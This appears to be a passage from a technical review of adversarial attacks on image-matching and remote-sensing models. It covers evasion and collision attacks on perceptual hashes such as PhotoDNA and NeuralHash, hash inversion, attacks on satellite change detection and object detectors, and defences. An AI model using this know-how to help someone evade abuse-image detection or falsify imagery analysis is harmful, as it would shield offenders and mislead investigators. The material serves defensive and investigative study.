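Jain and colleagues tested evasion with an attacker who could compute the hash of any image but did not know how the algorithm worked. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023), in *Squint Hard Enough*, focused on collisions, with an attacker who could also compute the hash of any image. They could include PhotoDNA, whose design Microsoft keeps secret, because what appears to be a working copy leaked in 2021. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and attacked it with full knowledge of its internals. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Atkscopes*, used one method to attack four hashing algorithms.

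| Study | Hashes | Images attacked | Successful evasions | Successful collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | pHash (two versions), aHash, dHash, PDQ | 10,000 per hash | over 99.9% | – |
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | 10,000 | 98–100% | 91% |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA, PDQ | 30 pairs | one example shown | PhotoDNA up to 90%, PDQ 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash | 50 | 100% | 92–100% |

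These percentages measure different things. Struppek and colleagues counted an evasion as successful if a single bit of the hash changed, which would defeat only a system that requires identical codes. But the result does not depend on that definition, because the attack still succeeded on every image, with little visible damage, when they continued it until more than half of the bits had changed. For collisions, they required an identical hash, but each image had to match only the nearest of 20,580 targets, which is easier than matching one particular picture.

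The PhotoDNA figure is less certain because Prokos and colleagues report 17 successes in 30 pairs in their text, but success rates between 83% and 90% in their tables, depending on the version of the attack.

The results also depend on the threshold. Prokos and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both set it by comparing 157 different photographs with one another and choosing a value near the smallest distance they found. For PDQ this gave 90 and 92 bits. Jain and colleagues estimate that a threshold of 90 would make PDQ useless with a large database. If so, a real operator would need a stricter threshold, which would make evasion easier and collisions harder than in these tests. Prokos and colleagues did produce identical PDQ hashes for every pair by running the attack longer, but this added considerable visible noise. For PhotoDNA, the two groups used the same 157 photographs but chose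 thresholds of 1,800 and 3,855. Nobody outside the companies that use PhotoDNA can easily say which is more realistic.

The visibility of the changes matters because a person may look at the picture later. Jain and colleagues describe most of their alterations as imperceptible, but they include typical changes of up to 0.10 of the full range, or about 25 levels out of 255. That is more than ten times the largest change allowed in the attacks that ruined the change detection models described earlier. The alterations are smooth, so they are less conspicuous than noise of the same strength, but an attentive analyst might well notice some of them.

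Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. An attack on one PhotoDNA image took Prokos and colleagues about four hours with a graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues needed half an hour on an ordinary desktop processor, but their attack changed the image more. They attribute the faster attack to altering the image at the scale at which each hash extracts its features.

### What a hash reveals

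Struppek and colleagues trained a neural network to predict what an image shows from its NeuralHash code alone. With 1,000 possible classes, its top prediction was right 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. For pictures of websites, it was right 52% of the time. A single prediction is weak evidence, but someone with many hashes from one person could form a fair idea of what that person photographs.

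Inversion attacks try to recreate a picture from its hash. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) presents the first known inversion attacks on PDQ and NeuralHash, and also reports success against PhotoDNA. The output can only be an approximation, since a 256-bit code cannot hold the detail of a photograph. Researchers still disagree about PhotoDNA. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* mentions an earlier study that found PhotoDNA hashes resistant to attempts to infer a picture's content. Until researchers settle this, it would be unwise to publish a list of hashes on the assumption that it reveals nothing about the pictures.

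### Newer hashes and learned copy detection

Recent systems rely mostly on neural networks. Some produce bits, as NeuralHash does, while others compare the network's full descriptors, also called embeddings, as place recognition software does. SSCD, a widely used embedding model, was trained specifically to recognise copies.

In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight such systems on photographs and generated images. They defined the attack success rate as the share of correctly matched copies that no longer match after the attack, and averaged it over three limits on the total change to the image. The success rate was 98.6% for white-box attacks. For black-box attacks it averaged 20.6%, ranging from zero for two of the systems to 73.1% for SSCD.

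The two systems that resisted every black-box attack were trained with methods designed to give provable robustness, but both have the serious flaw of matching unrelated images. One matched every unrelated pair in the test, so its resistance to evasion is meaningless. The other matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs, and at that rate almost every search of an archive of a few hundred pictures would return a false match.

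Embeddings are also open to collisions. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) notes that an attacker with access to the embedding model can force two different images to have high similarity. So newer architecture has not removed the basic weakness, although it has made systems better, if unevenly, at handling ordinary edits.

### Cropping, mirroring and overlays

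Anyone with an image editor can make these changes without knowing anything about the hash. Struppek and colleagues measured how the changes affect NeuralHash, using almost 1.3 million images. The last column compares the average with a threshold of 17 bits, which Zhang and colleagues derived from 157 photographs.

| Change | Bits changed, on average | Exceeds 17 of 96 bits? |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate compression | about 2% | no |
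| Rotation by 1 degree | just over 5% | no |
| Shift by 32 pixels in both directions | about 11% | no |
| Horizontal mirroring | 29% | yes |
| Rotation by 32 degrees | over 30% | yes |
| Vertical mirroring | 37% | yes |

Mirroring is a particular problem because it loses no information, so the recipient can flip the picture back. An investigator can take the easy precaution of flipping the picture before searching.

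The evidence on PDQ is contradictory. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) found it near perfect on resized and converted images but much worse after rotation or cropping. Prokos and colleagues report that it recognised 99% to 100% of cropped copies but only 34% to 54% of compressed ones. The two tests used different images and thresholds, but that hardly explains a reversal. The 2019 result is easier to believe, because compression is the kind of change PDQ's designers had in mind.

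Learned systems do better when the edits are mild. In Sun and colleagues' tests, ordinary transformations hid fewer than 1% of copies from any of the eight systems, though mirroring is not among the transformations they list. But *LCMem* (2025), which presents a detector for images that a generative model has memorised, reports that competing copy detectors lost performance quickly as the alterations grew stronger.

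The main evidence on overlays is a single worked example in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026), which compares a generated picture with the training image it copied. Covering 10% of the image reduced the ORB feature similarity score to 0.18, and rotating it by 30 degrees reduced a structural similarity measure to 0.195. A score that combined several measures still gave the right decision. This suggests that different measures fail on different edits, but one picture is not enough to establish how often.

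### Searching for an image that has no past

Reverse image search engines apply the same kinds of comparison to a very large index. *It's Not What It Looks Like* (Hao, Luo and colleagues, 2021) reports black-box attacks on real search engines, with moderate success against Google and Yandex. This is rare evidence from live services, and it shows that an attacker does not always need a copy of the software. But it is five years old, and either engine may behave quite differently today.

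Someone can also use a generative model to redraw an old photograph, which changes the fine detail everywhere but may keep the layout. Hashes such as PDQ, which record the coarse pattern of light and dark, should still match a faithful redrawing. If the redrawing changes the viewpoint or rearranges the scene, all of these systems would probably treat it as a different picture. Few studies have measured either case directly, so an investigator should not assume that a search would find the original.

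A picture that a model generated from scratch usually has no original, so a reverse image search can work perfectly and return nothing. The exception is when the model reproduces one of its training images, which copy detection can sometimes reveal. Otherwise, an empty result is almost no help in distinguishing a generated picture from a genuine photograph taken that morning, because an investigator should expect the same result for both. An old picture can also return nothing if the engine never indexed it or if somebody altered it to evade the search.

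A match is more informative, if the investigator looks at both images. An earlier copy can prove that a picture does not show today's events, but finding several copies of a synthetic image establishes only that people have shared it. Deciding whether it is synthetic takes other methods, such as dedicated detectors.

### Secrecy, second hashes and human review

Microsoft has long kept PhotoDNA's design confidential. According to Prokos and colleagues, companies that want the software must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the terms of the cloud version restrict access even to scan results. The leak shows that such secrecy can fail, and it cannot work at all for software like NeuralHash that runs on the user's device.

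Secrecy appears to make attacks harder for as long as it lasts. Prokos and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each hash and attacked the imitation. None of the resulting images worked against the real PhotoDNA or PDQ, but the imitations were poor, and better ones might have done more. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices, states that attacks on one perceptual hash are highly likely to confuse others too. The failure of these attacks and the average of 20.6% for black-box attacks on newer systems suggest that this claim is too broad.

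Raising the threshold is a poor response to evasion because false matches increase much faster than the change an attacker has to make. Jain and colleagues studied a version of pHash whose main step can be analysed exactly. In that step, the smallest change that evades detection is proportional to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1.6 means the attacker must make a change 2.7 times as large, but it also raises the estimated number of false matches from 18 million to 660 million a day.

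Operators can also store hashes of mirrored and rotated versions of each picture. These help to catch those particular edits, but *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* found that using them effectively required a substantial change in the match threshold. Storing hashes of attacked versions looks less promising. Jain and colleagues attacked each of 100 images 50 times and found that the distance between the resulting hashes was about equal to the match threshold, so storing one would rarely help to catch another.

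Adding a second, different hash is better in principle. If the system requires both hashes to match, an attacker trying to cause a false match must produce a collision in both at once. If it accepts a match from either, an attacker trying to avoid detection must evade both, but the false matches from each hash add up. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of features but did not test this. A convincing test of two hashes, or of any combination of checks, would need an adaptive attack aimed at all of them together.

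Sun and colleagues tested their own defence, DualShield, against attackers who knew about it. DualShield compares many slightly noisy versions of the two images and takes the majority result. It also alters each reference image before publication so that later copies are harder to alter enough to avoid a match. The success rate of white-box attacks fell from 98.6% to 11.8%, and that of black-box attacks fell from 20.6% to 1.3%. For SSCD, however, the share of copies that escaped through ordinary edits rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of cropping and rotation. An attacker whose computed attack is blocked could therefore crop the picture instead.

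The defence also suits platforms better than investigators. An investigator cannot alter a photograph someone else has already published, and would be reluctant to alter evidence anyway. Without that alteration, white-box attacks succeeded 43.8% of the time and black-box attacks 18%, only slightly less often than with no defence. DualShield has a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only changes less than a hundredth as large as the weakest attack tested.

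Human review works well against collisions, since a person can see at once that the flagged image is not the one in the database. But reviewers must be able to see the image, which end-to-end encryption is meant to prevent, and must not have too many to check. Jain and colleagues estimated that even the strictest PDQ threshold they considered would send reviewers about a million innocent pictures a day. Some operators would wait for several matches before reviewing an account. In a simple model by Jain and colleagues, waiting helped little once offenders altered their pictures, because the altered pictures triggered matches about as rarely as innocent ones did.

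Reviewing matches does not catch evasion, because an image that fails to match never reaches a reviewer. An investigator is better placed than a platform to deal with evasion, since they are already looking at the picture and can search again with a mirrored version, a cropped detail or a different search engine.

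## Can change detection be made to miss a change or invent one?

In the laboratory, researchers have made change detection software miss real changes, report changes that never happened and, most reliably, describe real changes wrongly. They have studied these attacks much less than attacks on perceptual hashes. Most of the evidence comes from white-box experiments by Yu and colleagues, who also cite a physical attack on software that detects new buildings.

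### From two images to a change map

Change detection software needs aligned images, because a roof that has shifted by a few pixels leaves a strip of apparent change along its edges. The usual correction estimates how far each part of the image has moved, but *SAM-Based Building Change Detection with Distribution-Aware Fourier Adaptation and Edge-Constrained Warping* (2025) describes this method as vulnerable to background noise.

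A neural network then turns each image into features, which are numerical descriptions of small areas. Many models run the same network on both images, so an unchanged roof gets similar features on both dates. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), who study building damage in conflict zones, explain that researchers moved to this design because errors accumulated across the separate stages of earlier methods. The model compares the two sets of features by subtracting one from the other, or by passing both to further layers trained to compare them.

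A semantic change detection model produces three results for each pixel: a land-cover label for the earlier date, another for the later date, and a decision on whether the pixel has changed. The final map shows both labels for pixels marked "changed" and leaves the rest blank. For a new building in the compound, the correct results are "bare ground", "building" and "changed". If an attacker reverses only the decision, the building disappears from the map even though both labels are right. If the attacker alters only the later label, the map may show bare ground turning into a pond.

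The attacker also has two images to work on. Suppose that a pixel has the value 120 on both dates and the budget is 2/255. An attacker who can alter both images can set one value to 118 and the other to 122, creating a difference of 4 from two changes of 2. The two images often reach the analyst by different routes as well. The earlier one may have been in an archive for years, while the later one arrived this morning, and an attacker who can reach either has some influence over the comparison. (Someone who supplies both pictures could simply fabricate them, in which case the software may be working correctly.)

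### Six models under attack

Yu and colleagues used four public datasets of aligned image pairs. HiUCD-Mini and SECOND show cities, JL1 shows farmland and LandsatSCD shows dryland. One pixel spans 10 centimetres of ground in HiUCD-Mini and 30 metres in LandsatSCD. The six models come from three families. Convolutional networks build their description of an image from small neighbourhoods, transformers relate distant parts of the image directly, and state-space models scan the image while keeping a running summary of what they have processed.

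The standard attack was the ten-step PGD described earlier, with the full budget of 2/255 for each image. The main F-score, from 0 to 100, counts a changed pixel as correct only if the model finds the change and labels it correctly. A separate location score ignores the labels. The table gives averages over the four collections. Its last two columns show the share of the location score each model lost, first under the standard attack and then under an attack aimed at location.

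| Model | Family | Semantic-change score, before | Semantic-change score, attacked | Location score lost, standard attack | Location score lost, location attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | convolutional | 61.5 | 10.8 | 25% | 70% |
| EGMSNet | convolutional | 74.3 | 8.4 | 23% | 86% |
| BGSNet | transformer | 70.6 | 8.0 | 32% | 72% |
| CPGNet | transformer | 75.2 | 8.2 | 28% | 76% |
| ChangeMamba | state-space | 76.0 | 8.3 | 28% | 80% |
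| FoBa | state-space | 73.5 | 11.3 | 23% | 85% |

Under the standard attack, every model became practically useless for describing change, and no family did clearly better than the others. The models still located changes fairly well, but only because the attack targeted the labelled map. The most extreme example is FoBa on HiUCD-Mini. The standard attack cut its semantic-change score by 92% and its location score by only 1.5%, but the attack on location cut the location score by 98%.

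The standard attack's loss function probably explains much of this gap. The function multiplies each pixel's land-cover scores by its change score. Once the land-cover label is wrong, a high change score makes the loss larger, so the attack often does better by leaving the pixel marked as changed.

Attacking location also removed 73 to 89% of the semantic-change score, because a description of a change counts only if the model has detected that change. Attacking only the land-cover labels removed 59 to 75%. Attacking all the outputs at once removed 78 to 85%, slightly less than the standard attack's 85 to 90%. A supplier's claim that a product withstood an attack therefore means little unless the supplier says which output the attack targeted.

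The losses behind these averages varied widely between collections. HRSCD4's semantic-change score fell by 99% on JL1 but by 56% on LandsatSCD. Yu and colleagues caution that the collections differ in too many ways to attribute such gaps to any one cause.

### Hidden, invented and mislabelled changes

An analyst cannot tell from these scores whether a building has vanished from the map or a hundred false ones have appeared. Yu and colleagues therefore calculate three failure rates:

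Suppressed change = changed pixels found before the attack but missed under it ÷ changed pixels found before the attack

Invented change = unchanged pixels marked as changed under the attack ÷ all unchanged pixels

Wrong transition = changed pixels found under the attack but given a wrong before-and-after pair ÷ changed pixels found under the attack

Suppose two images of the compound each have 1,000 pixels. In the later image, a new building covers 100 of them, and the other 900 have not changed.

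| | Before the attack | Under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels found | 80 | 65 |
| Of these, with the right transition | 70 | 7 |
| Unchanged pixels marked as changed | 18 | 63 |

The attack hides 20 of the 80 changed pixels that the model had found, so the rate of suppressed change is 20/80, or 25%. The model also finds 5 changed pixels that it had missed, for a total of 65. The rate of invented change is 63/900, or 7%. Of the 65 changed pixels found under the attack, 58 (89%) have a wrong transition.

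With the same counts, the semantic-change score falls much further than the location score. The F-score is twice the number of correct pixels, divided by the sum of the number marked as changed and the number that really changed. The location score falls from 2 × 80/(98 + 100), or 81%, to 2 × 65/(128 + 100), or 57%, a relative loss of 29%. If a pixel counts as correct only when both labels are right, the semantic-change score falls from 71% to 6%, a relative loss of 91%.

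These are the ranges that Yu and colleagues found across the six models under the standard attack:

| Images | Suppressed change | Invented change | Wrong transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiUCD-Mini | 2–19% | 5–18% | 99–100% |
| JL1 | 2–44% | 18–67% | 97–100% |
| LandsatSCD | 16–35% | 4–24% | 70–91% |
| SECOND | 3–32% | 24–47% | 95–99% |

Wrong transitions are the most consistent failure, and they could easily go unnoticed because the changed area on the map may still have a plausible outline. Invented changes are easier to notice, since an analyst will probably suspect a software error if a quarter of a city is marked as changed when little has changed there.

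Hiding changes worked least consistently, but the attack was untargeted. An attack targeted at "no change" would probably hide more changes, but Yu and colleagues did not test one. They also do not report whether the attack on location caused errors mainly by hiding changes or by inventing them.

The rates for invented changes and wrong transitions also include errors the model would have made anyway. In the example, 18 of the 63 false alarms could have been there before the attack. A transition also counts as wrong if only one of its two labels is wrong. The table therefore overstates how many errors the attack added, though ordinary errors can't explain the sharp drop in the semantic-change scores.

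On SECOND, the models scored only 23 to 30 out of 100 for the building class even without an attack. The attack cut those scores by 29 to 69%.

### When the attacker can alter only one image

Keeping a trusted copy of the earlier image may not protect the comparison if the later image has been altered. Yu and colleagues used PGD to alter one image of each pair and left the other untouched. Altering the earlier image removed 60 to 73% of the semantic-change score, and altering the later one removed 53 to 70%. On average, altering the earlier image did slightly more damage to all six models, but on SECOND, altering the later image did more damage to three of them, so the pattern is not reliable.

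Altering one image also damaged the map labels for the other date. The score for the later date fell by 30 to 59% when the attack altered only the earlier image, and the score for the earlier date fell by 25 to 58% when it altered only the later image. The overall score gives the two dates roughly equal weight, so it could have fallen by only about half if the damage had been limited to the altered image's date.

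Altering one image can cause errors in the label map for the other in two ways. The model may mix features from both images before it assigns labels, so the alteration affects the untouched image's labels directly. Or those labels may stay correct while the change decision, which always depends on both images, goes wrong. Marking an area "unchanged" by mistake removes correct labels from the map, and marking it "changed" by mistake adds labels that don't belong there. The scores do not separate errors in the labels from errors in the change decision.

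In a related test, the attacker could alter both images but targeted the labels for only one date. The score for that date fell by 89 to 96%, and the score for the other date fell by 42 to 71%. So an attacker who wanted to falsify only the "after" label would probably also cause errors in the "before" label. However, this attack was not designed to avoid such errors, and one that was might cause fewer of them.

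### Noise, misalignment and borrowed perturbations

Random noise and small shifts did far less damage than computed perturbations, as the earlier averages show. Yu and colleagues shifted each image independently by up to one pixel in each direction, so the two images could end up two pixels apart. The effect depended heavily on the images. Shifting lowered the semantic-change score by 4 to 8% on LandsatSCD and by less than 0.5% on SECOND. A LandsatSCD pixel is 30 metres wide, so a small building can move off its pixel entirely.

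They did not test the larger misalignments that can result when an attacker defeats point matching. An attacker who knows nothing about the change detector could in principle disrupt the alignment so that the detector reports the resulting differences as changes. None of the studies described here measured such a combined attack.

The perturbations transferred weakly between models, as reported earlier, but the extent varied by pair. Each row of the table is the model used to compute the perturbation, and each column is the model attacked with it. The figures are the percentage of the semantic-change score lost, averaged over the four collections.

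| Computed on | HRSCD4 | EGMSNet | BGSNet | CPGNet | ChangeMamba | FoBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | 85.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| EGMSNet | 1.1 | 89.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| BGSNet | 0.6 | 1.9 | 89.2 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| CPGNet | 0.9 | 3.4 | 26.6 | 89.6 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| ChangeMamba | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 89.7 | 10.3 |
| FoBa | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 11.5 | 85.2 |

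Perturbations do not always transfer between networks of the same family. Those made against either of two convolutional networks, HRSCD4 and EGMSNet, barely affected the other.

Although BGSNet and CPGNet share an encoder, perturbations computed on CPGNet removed only 8% of BGSNet's score on LandsatSCD, compared with 53% on SECOND. Knowing a product's encoder may therefore help an attacker much more on some images than on others. HRSCD4 lost hardly anything to perturbations from other models, but it also had the lowest score on unaltered images and offered no protection against an attacker who had its parameters.

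### What full access leaves out

In the main experiments, white-box access included the correct labels. These may be the easiest part of that access for whoever runs the compound to get, since they know what they have built.

A real attacker's changes would also have to survive the processing that comes before change detection. Yu and colleagues perturbed images that were already aligned and fed them directly to the model. In a working system, an attacker who altered a file during delivery would be changing it before alignment. Alignment usually recalculates pixel values from their neighbours, which could weaken a perturbation of two steps out of 255. Compression might also weaken it. An attacker who knew the processing steps could try to allow for them, but the study did not test this.

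Timing is another obstacle to altering the earlier image. The experiment computed each perturbation using both images, but someone who tampers with an archive today does not have next month's image. An attack on the later image is more plausible, because the attacker may be able to buy or download the earlier one. The 53 to 70% figure for altering the later image is therefore more relevant to an analyst than the 85 to 90% for altering both.

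For these reasons, the study is best read as a worst-case test. It measures how much damage an attacker with this level of access could do, but doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to obtain that access. It covers only the attacks that Yu and colleagues tried, so a larger budget or an attack designed to hide one particular building could produce worse results for the analyst.

### A pattern on the ground

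The physical attack that Yu and colleagues cite comes from *Towards Generalizable Physical Attacks Against Remote Sensing Building Change Detection*, by Hao, Dang and Li (2025). It uses patches, present only in the later image, to mislead software that marks building changes without giving land-cover labels. According to Yu and colleagues, this shows that altering one image can disrupt the software's ability to locate changes. They do not give success rates, so their account supports the claim that such an attack is possible but does not show how often it would work.

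An attacker on the ground who runs the compound can alter only the later image, because a pattern laid out today won't appear in a photograph taken last year. The results of digital attacks on the later image are the nearest comparison, but only a rough one, because those attacks work within a limit on pixel changes that doesn't apply to a physical patch.

The type of software matters too, because a pattern on the ground is itself a change. Software that reports every kind of change might mark the pattern and draw attention to the spot the attacker wanted to hide. Building change detection is supposed to ignore anything that isn't a building, so a pattern on a new roof only has to stop the model from recognising the roof as part of a building. A pattern in an empty yard could make the model detect a building that isn't there.

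A successful patch could also have a lasting effect. Suppose it hides a new building in February and stays in place. If the analyst compares two images in March that both contain the building and the patch, there is no new building to detect. Comparing the latest image with one from before construction could reveal the building, though the patch might hide it again.

### Defences for image pairs

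Published defences designed for image pairs are hard to find, and Yu and colleagues did not test one. They mention their earlier method, UAD-RS, which uses a generative model to remove perturbations from images before analysis, but they developed it for tasks that use one image at a time. Cleaning two images separately could create false changes if the model redraws the same roof slightly differently each time.

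Recent work on making change detection more dependable mostly addresses natural differences between images. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Generalizable Remote Sensing Change Detection via Low-Rank Exchange Adaptation*, report that their method outperforms existing ones on image collections not used for training. They evaluated it on eight collections, without deliberate attacks. Such gains are useful to an analyst, but in the attack experiments, higher scores on unaltered images did not reliably mean greater resistance to attack.

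Yu and colleagues suggest several features that future models could include, such as more robust alignment and checks that the land-cover labels agree with the change decision. Such a check would catch some errors with little effort, such as a decision of "changed" when both labels are "bare ground". But it would miss a new building labelled as a change from "bare ground" to "pond", because the labels differ and the decision is "changed". Wrong transitions like this were the most consistent failure in the experiments.

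Comparing results from month to month might catch some of these attacks. The January image is the later image in one comparison and the earlier image in the next, so the model should label it much the same way both times. If an attack on the February image also changed the January labels, the mismatch between the two sets of January labels would be a warning. The check would miss an attack that affected only the change decision or the February labels, and an attacker who knew about the check could add a term to the attack's loss that penalises disagreement with the earlier January labels. Yu and colleagues recommend testing any defence against attacks on the labels, the change decision and the final map, with the attacker able to alter either image or both.

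## Can altered pixels defeat object and scene recognition?

In laboratory tests, researchers have made scene classifiers, object detectors and vision-language models fail by changing pixels in the image file, often on most of the images they tried. Some of these attacks worked well without access to the model, which attacks on change detection did not. The success rates are hard to compare because the studies allowed changes of very different sizes and defined success differently.

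### Hiding, inventing and relabelling

A scene classifier judges an image by its overall content (Huang and Hu, 2026, *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*) and returns the highest-scoring label on a fixed list. An attacker has to raise a wrong label's score above the right one's, for example so that the classifier labels an image of the compound "farmland" instead of "industrial".

An object detector gives the attacker more to aim at. For each candidate box, a typical detector computes a position, a confidence that the box contains an object, and a probability for each class. It multiplies the confidence by the highest class probability and reports the box if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the compound contains a warehouse and an empty yard:

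| | Confidence | Warehouse | Greenhouse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, unaltered | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | "warehouse" (0.72) |
| Warehouse, hidden | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | no box (0.48) |
| Warehouse, relabelled | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | "greenhouse" (0.72) |
| Yard, unaltered | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | no box (0.025) |
| Yard, invented object | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | "warehouse" (0.72) |

Hiding the warehouse takes the smallest change in this example. But detectors usually compute several overlapping candidate boxes for one object and discard the duplicates, so the attacker has to push the scores of all these boxes below the threshold. To invent an object, the attacker has to raise only one box's score above the threshold, although that score may start close to zero. Relabelling leaves the box in place, and an analyst who looks inside it will still see a warehouse.

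These goals need different attacks. Lowering confidence scores everywhere hides objects but cannot create false detections, and changing only the class probabilities may leave every bounding box in place.

### Detectors under attack

Dai et al. (2024), in *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, used full access to the models to attack versions 4 and 5 of YOLO, a family of fast detectors. Over ten steps, they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 6 units, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds most of the real objects and reports few wrong boxes. A box is correct only if it has the right label and overlaps the real object closely enough.

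On one collection of overhead images, a new attack cut YOLOv4's mean average precision (mAP) from 89.5% to 0.8%. Across five combinations of model and image collection, the best version of the attack reduced mAP to between 0.8% and 6.6%. An ordinary iterative attack caused most of the same damage, reducing YOLOv4's mAP to 3.1%, while a single-step attack left it at 68%, so repeated steps mattered here as they did in change detection.

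The new part of their method is a loss term that stretches the predicted boxes. This lowers mAP because a stretched box no longer fits its object, but an analyst might still look in the right place. The term weakened the attack on crowded objects. Precision for vehicles under attack rose from 0.3% to 2.2%, because a stretched box around one car can fit the car next to it.

A single mAP figure also does not distinguish hidden objects from invented or relabelled ones, and Dai et al. did not measure these separately. Their results show that an attacker with full access can make a detector's output useless. Whoever runs the compound would probably prefer to erase one building and leave the rest of the output looking normal, which is a different and possibly harder task. Selective attacks are possible in at least one related task, segmentation, where software assigns a land-cover label to every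 pixel. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites one that targets particular classes.

### One perturbation for every image

In the first study on satellite images, *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018), Czaja, Fendley and colleagues digitally pasted an opaque coloured square, 30 to 50 metres wide on the ground, into the centre of each scene. They had full access to the classifier and tested each square on a series of at least eight images of the same place. When they computed the square from one image, the classifier returned the label they wanted for 12–19% of images, depending on the square's size. Computing it from four images raised this to 31–53%.

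Those rates cover the whole series, including the images used to compute the square, so they probably overstate how well it would work on later images. Czaja and colleagues also report no comparison with a plain square covering the same part of the scene. That comparison matters more for the total error rates of 38 to 67%, which include every wrong label, than for the targeted rates.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images*, computed a single perturbation that can be added to any image. They computed it from 50 images in each of 38 classes and tested it on 9,158 others. The widely quoted attack success rate of 97.09%, meaning the share of altered images that the classifier labels wrongly, is for a perturbation computed and tested on the same network, ResNet101. When they computed the perturbation on one network and tested it on another,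 the rate was between 72% and 93%.

The perturbation was fairly strong. Wang and colleagues limited it to 10 levels out of 255 during the main calculation, then strengthened it in areas that the classifier relied on and weakened it elsewhere. The total size they report implies a typical change of nearly 9 levels per pixel value in the ResNet101 version. The attacks on change detection allowed changes of at most 2 levels.

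An attacker can add a universal perturbation to each new image without further calculation, but using it widely could reveal the attack. On one network, more than 88% of the test images received one of three labels. An analyst who saw most of a month's images labelled "storage tank" would suspect a fault, although the pattern would not be visible in a single altered image.

### Without access to the model

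Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, looked for weaknesses that different networks share. They started from the observation that networks of different designs often respond to similar simple patterns in their early layers. Their attack blends ten images of different classes, then alters the victim image until its early-layer features in a substitute network resemble those of the blend. The alterations are also designed to make the substitute mislabel the image.

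The success rate was the share of test images that the network labelled wrongly, including the few it would have got wrong without the attack. In one test, perturbations computed on the network ResNet18 were used against another, Inception-v3. An ordinary iterative attack succeeded on 32% of images. Attacking the early features as well raised this to 65%, and smoothing the direction of the steps raised it to 71%.

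They then used a variant of the attack to build a public test set of images altered to mislead ResNet18, and tested 15 other classifiers on it. On the larger of two image collections, those classifiers correctly labelled 88 to 96% of the original images but only 6 to 23% of the altered versions. On the smaller collection, their accuracy fell from 90 to 98% on the originals to between 17 and 41% on the altered versions.

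These are large effects for an attack without access to the target, but the attacker had an advantage because the substitute and the targets had learned from the same training images, which an outsider would not normally have. Xu and Ghamisi also give the perturbation level as "1", over five steps, without stating the unit. They conclude that deeper networks resist better, but some of their results do not fit this. DenseNets with 121, 169 and 201 layers all scored about 10% on the altered images of the larger collection.

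Later work removed the need for the training images. Developers often download a network trained on everyday photographs and retrain its last layers on overhead images. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker has the downloaded network but has no overhead images and knows nothing about the retrained network. They computed universal perturbations, with a budget of 16/255, that drive 12 of the downloaded network's internal values far above their normal range.

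When a classifier was built on the same downloaded network used for the attack, its accuracy fell from 87–94% to 5–28%. When it was built on a different network, accuracy fell by 21 to 71 percentage points. Some of these pairs of networks belonged to the same family, and several networks had learned from the same collection of everyday photographs, so Bai and colleagues go too far in describing them as having no similarities in design or training. They also kept most of each downloaded network unchanged, and did not test whether retraining all of it would weaken the attack.

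These classifier results are much more worrying than the 4.4% average for transferred perturbations in change detection, and they support Yu and colleagues' warning not to treat that low figure as proof of security. But they do not establish that change detection would fail as badly, because Bai and colleagues' attack had a budget eight times as large and classification is easier to disrupt, since it takes only a single wrong label.

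### Radar and multispectral images

Multispectral sensors record visible light and bands such as near-infrared, and hyperspectral sensors record hundreds of narrow bands. Radar sends out microwaves and measures what returns, so it works at night and through cloud. Huang and Hu note that radar images carry information about the roughness and structure of surfaces.

An attacker who edits the finished file can largely ignore how the sensor formed the image, because the network receives numbers in every case and the same gradient methods apply. Bai and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which standard white-box attacks worked against classifiers of both optical and radar images. Wang and colleagues cite a universal perturbation for radar.

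Extra bands may even help the attacker by providing more values to change. In the earlier linear example, going from three bands to eight would multiply a computed perturbation's advantage over random noise by about 1.6. A real network might offset this by giving each value less weight.

Xu and Ghamisi tested segmentation on images made from near-infrared, red and green bands. They computed perturbations on one network and passed the altered images to 13 others. The other networks' average F-scores fell by 33 to 70 points on aerial images of the German city of Vaihingen and by 12 to 40 points on satellite images of Zurich. One network labelled most of the altered Vaihingen pixels as low vegetation and most of the altered Zurich pixels as buildings. The attack therefore hid buildings in Vaihingen and produced false ones in Zurich, although the attacker chose neither result.

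They suggest that networks that use context from the whole image resist attacks better. One such network did comparatively well, but PSPNet, which also uses wide context, lost 62 points on Vaihingen and only 12 on Zurich. They did not repeat the test with visible bands alone, so it is unclear from the results whether infrared makes an attack easier or harder.

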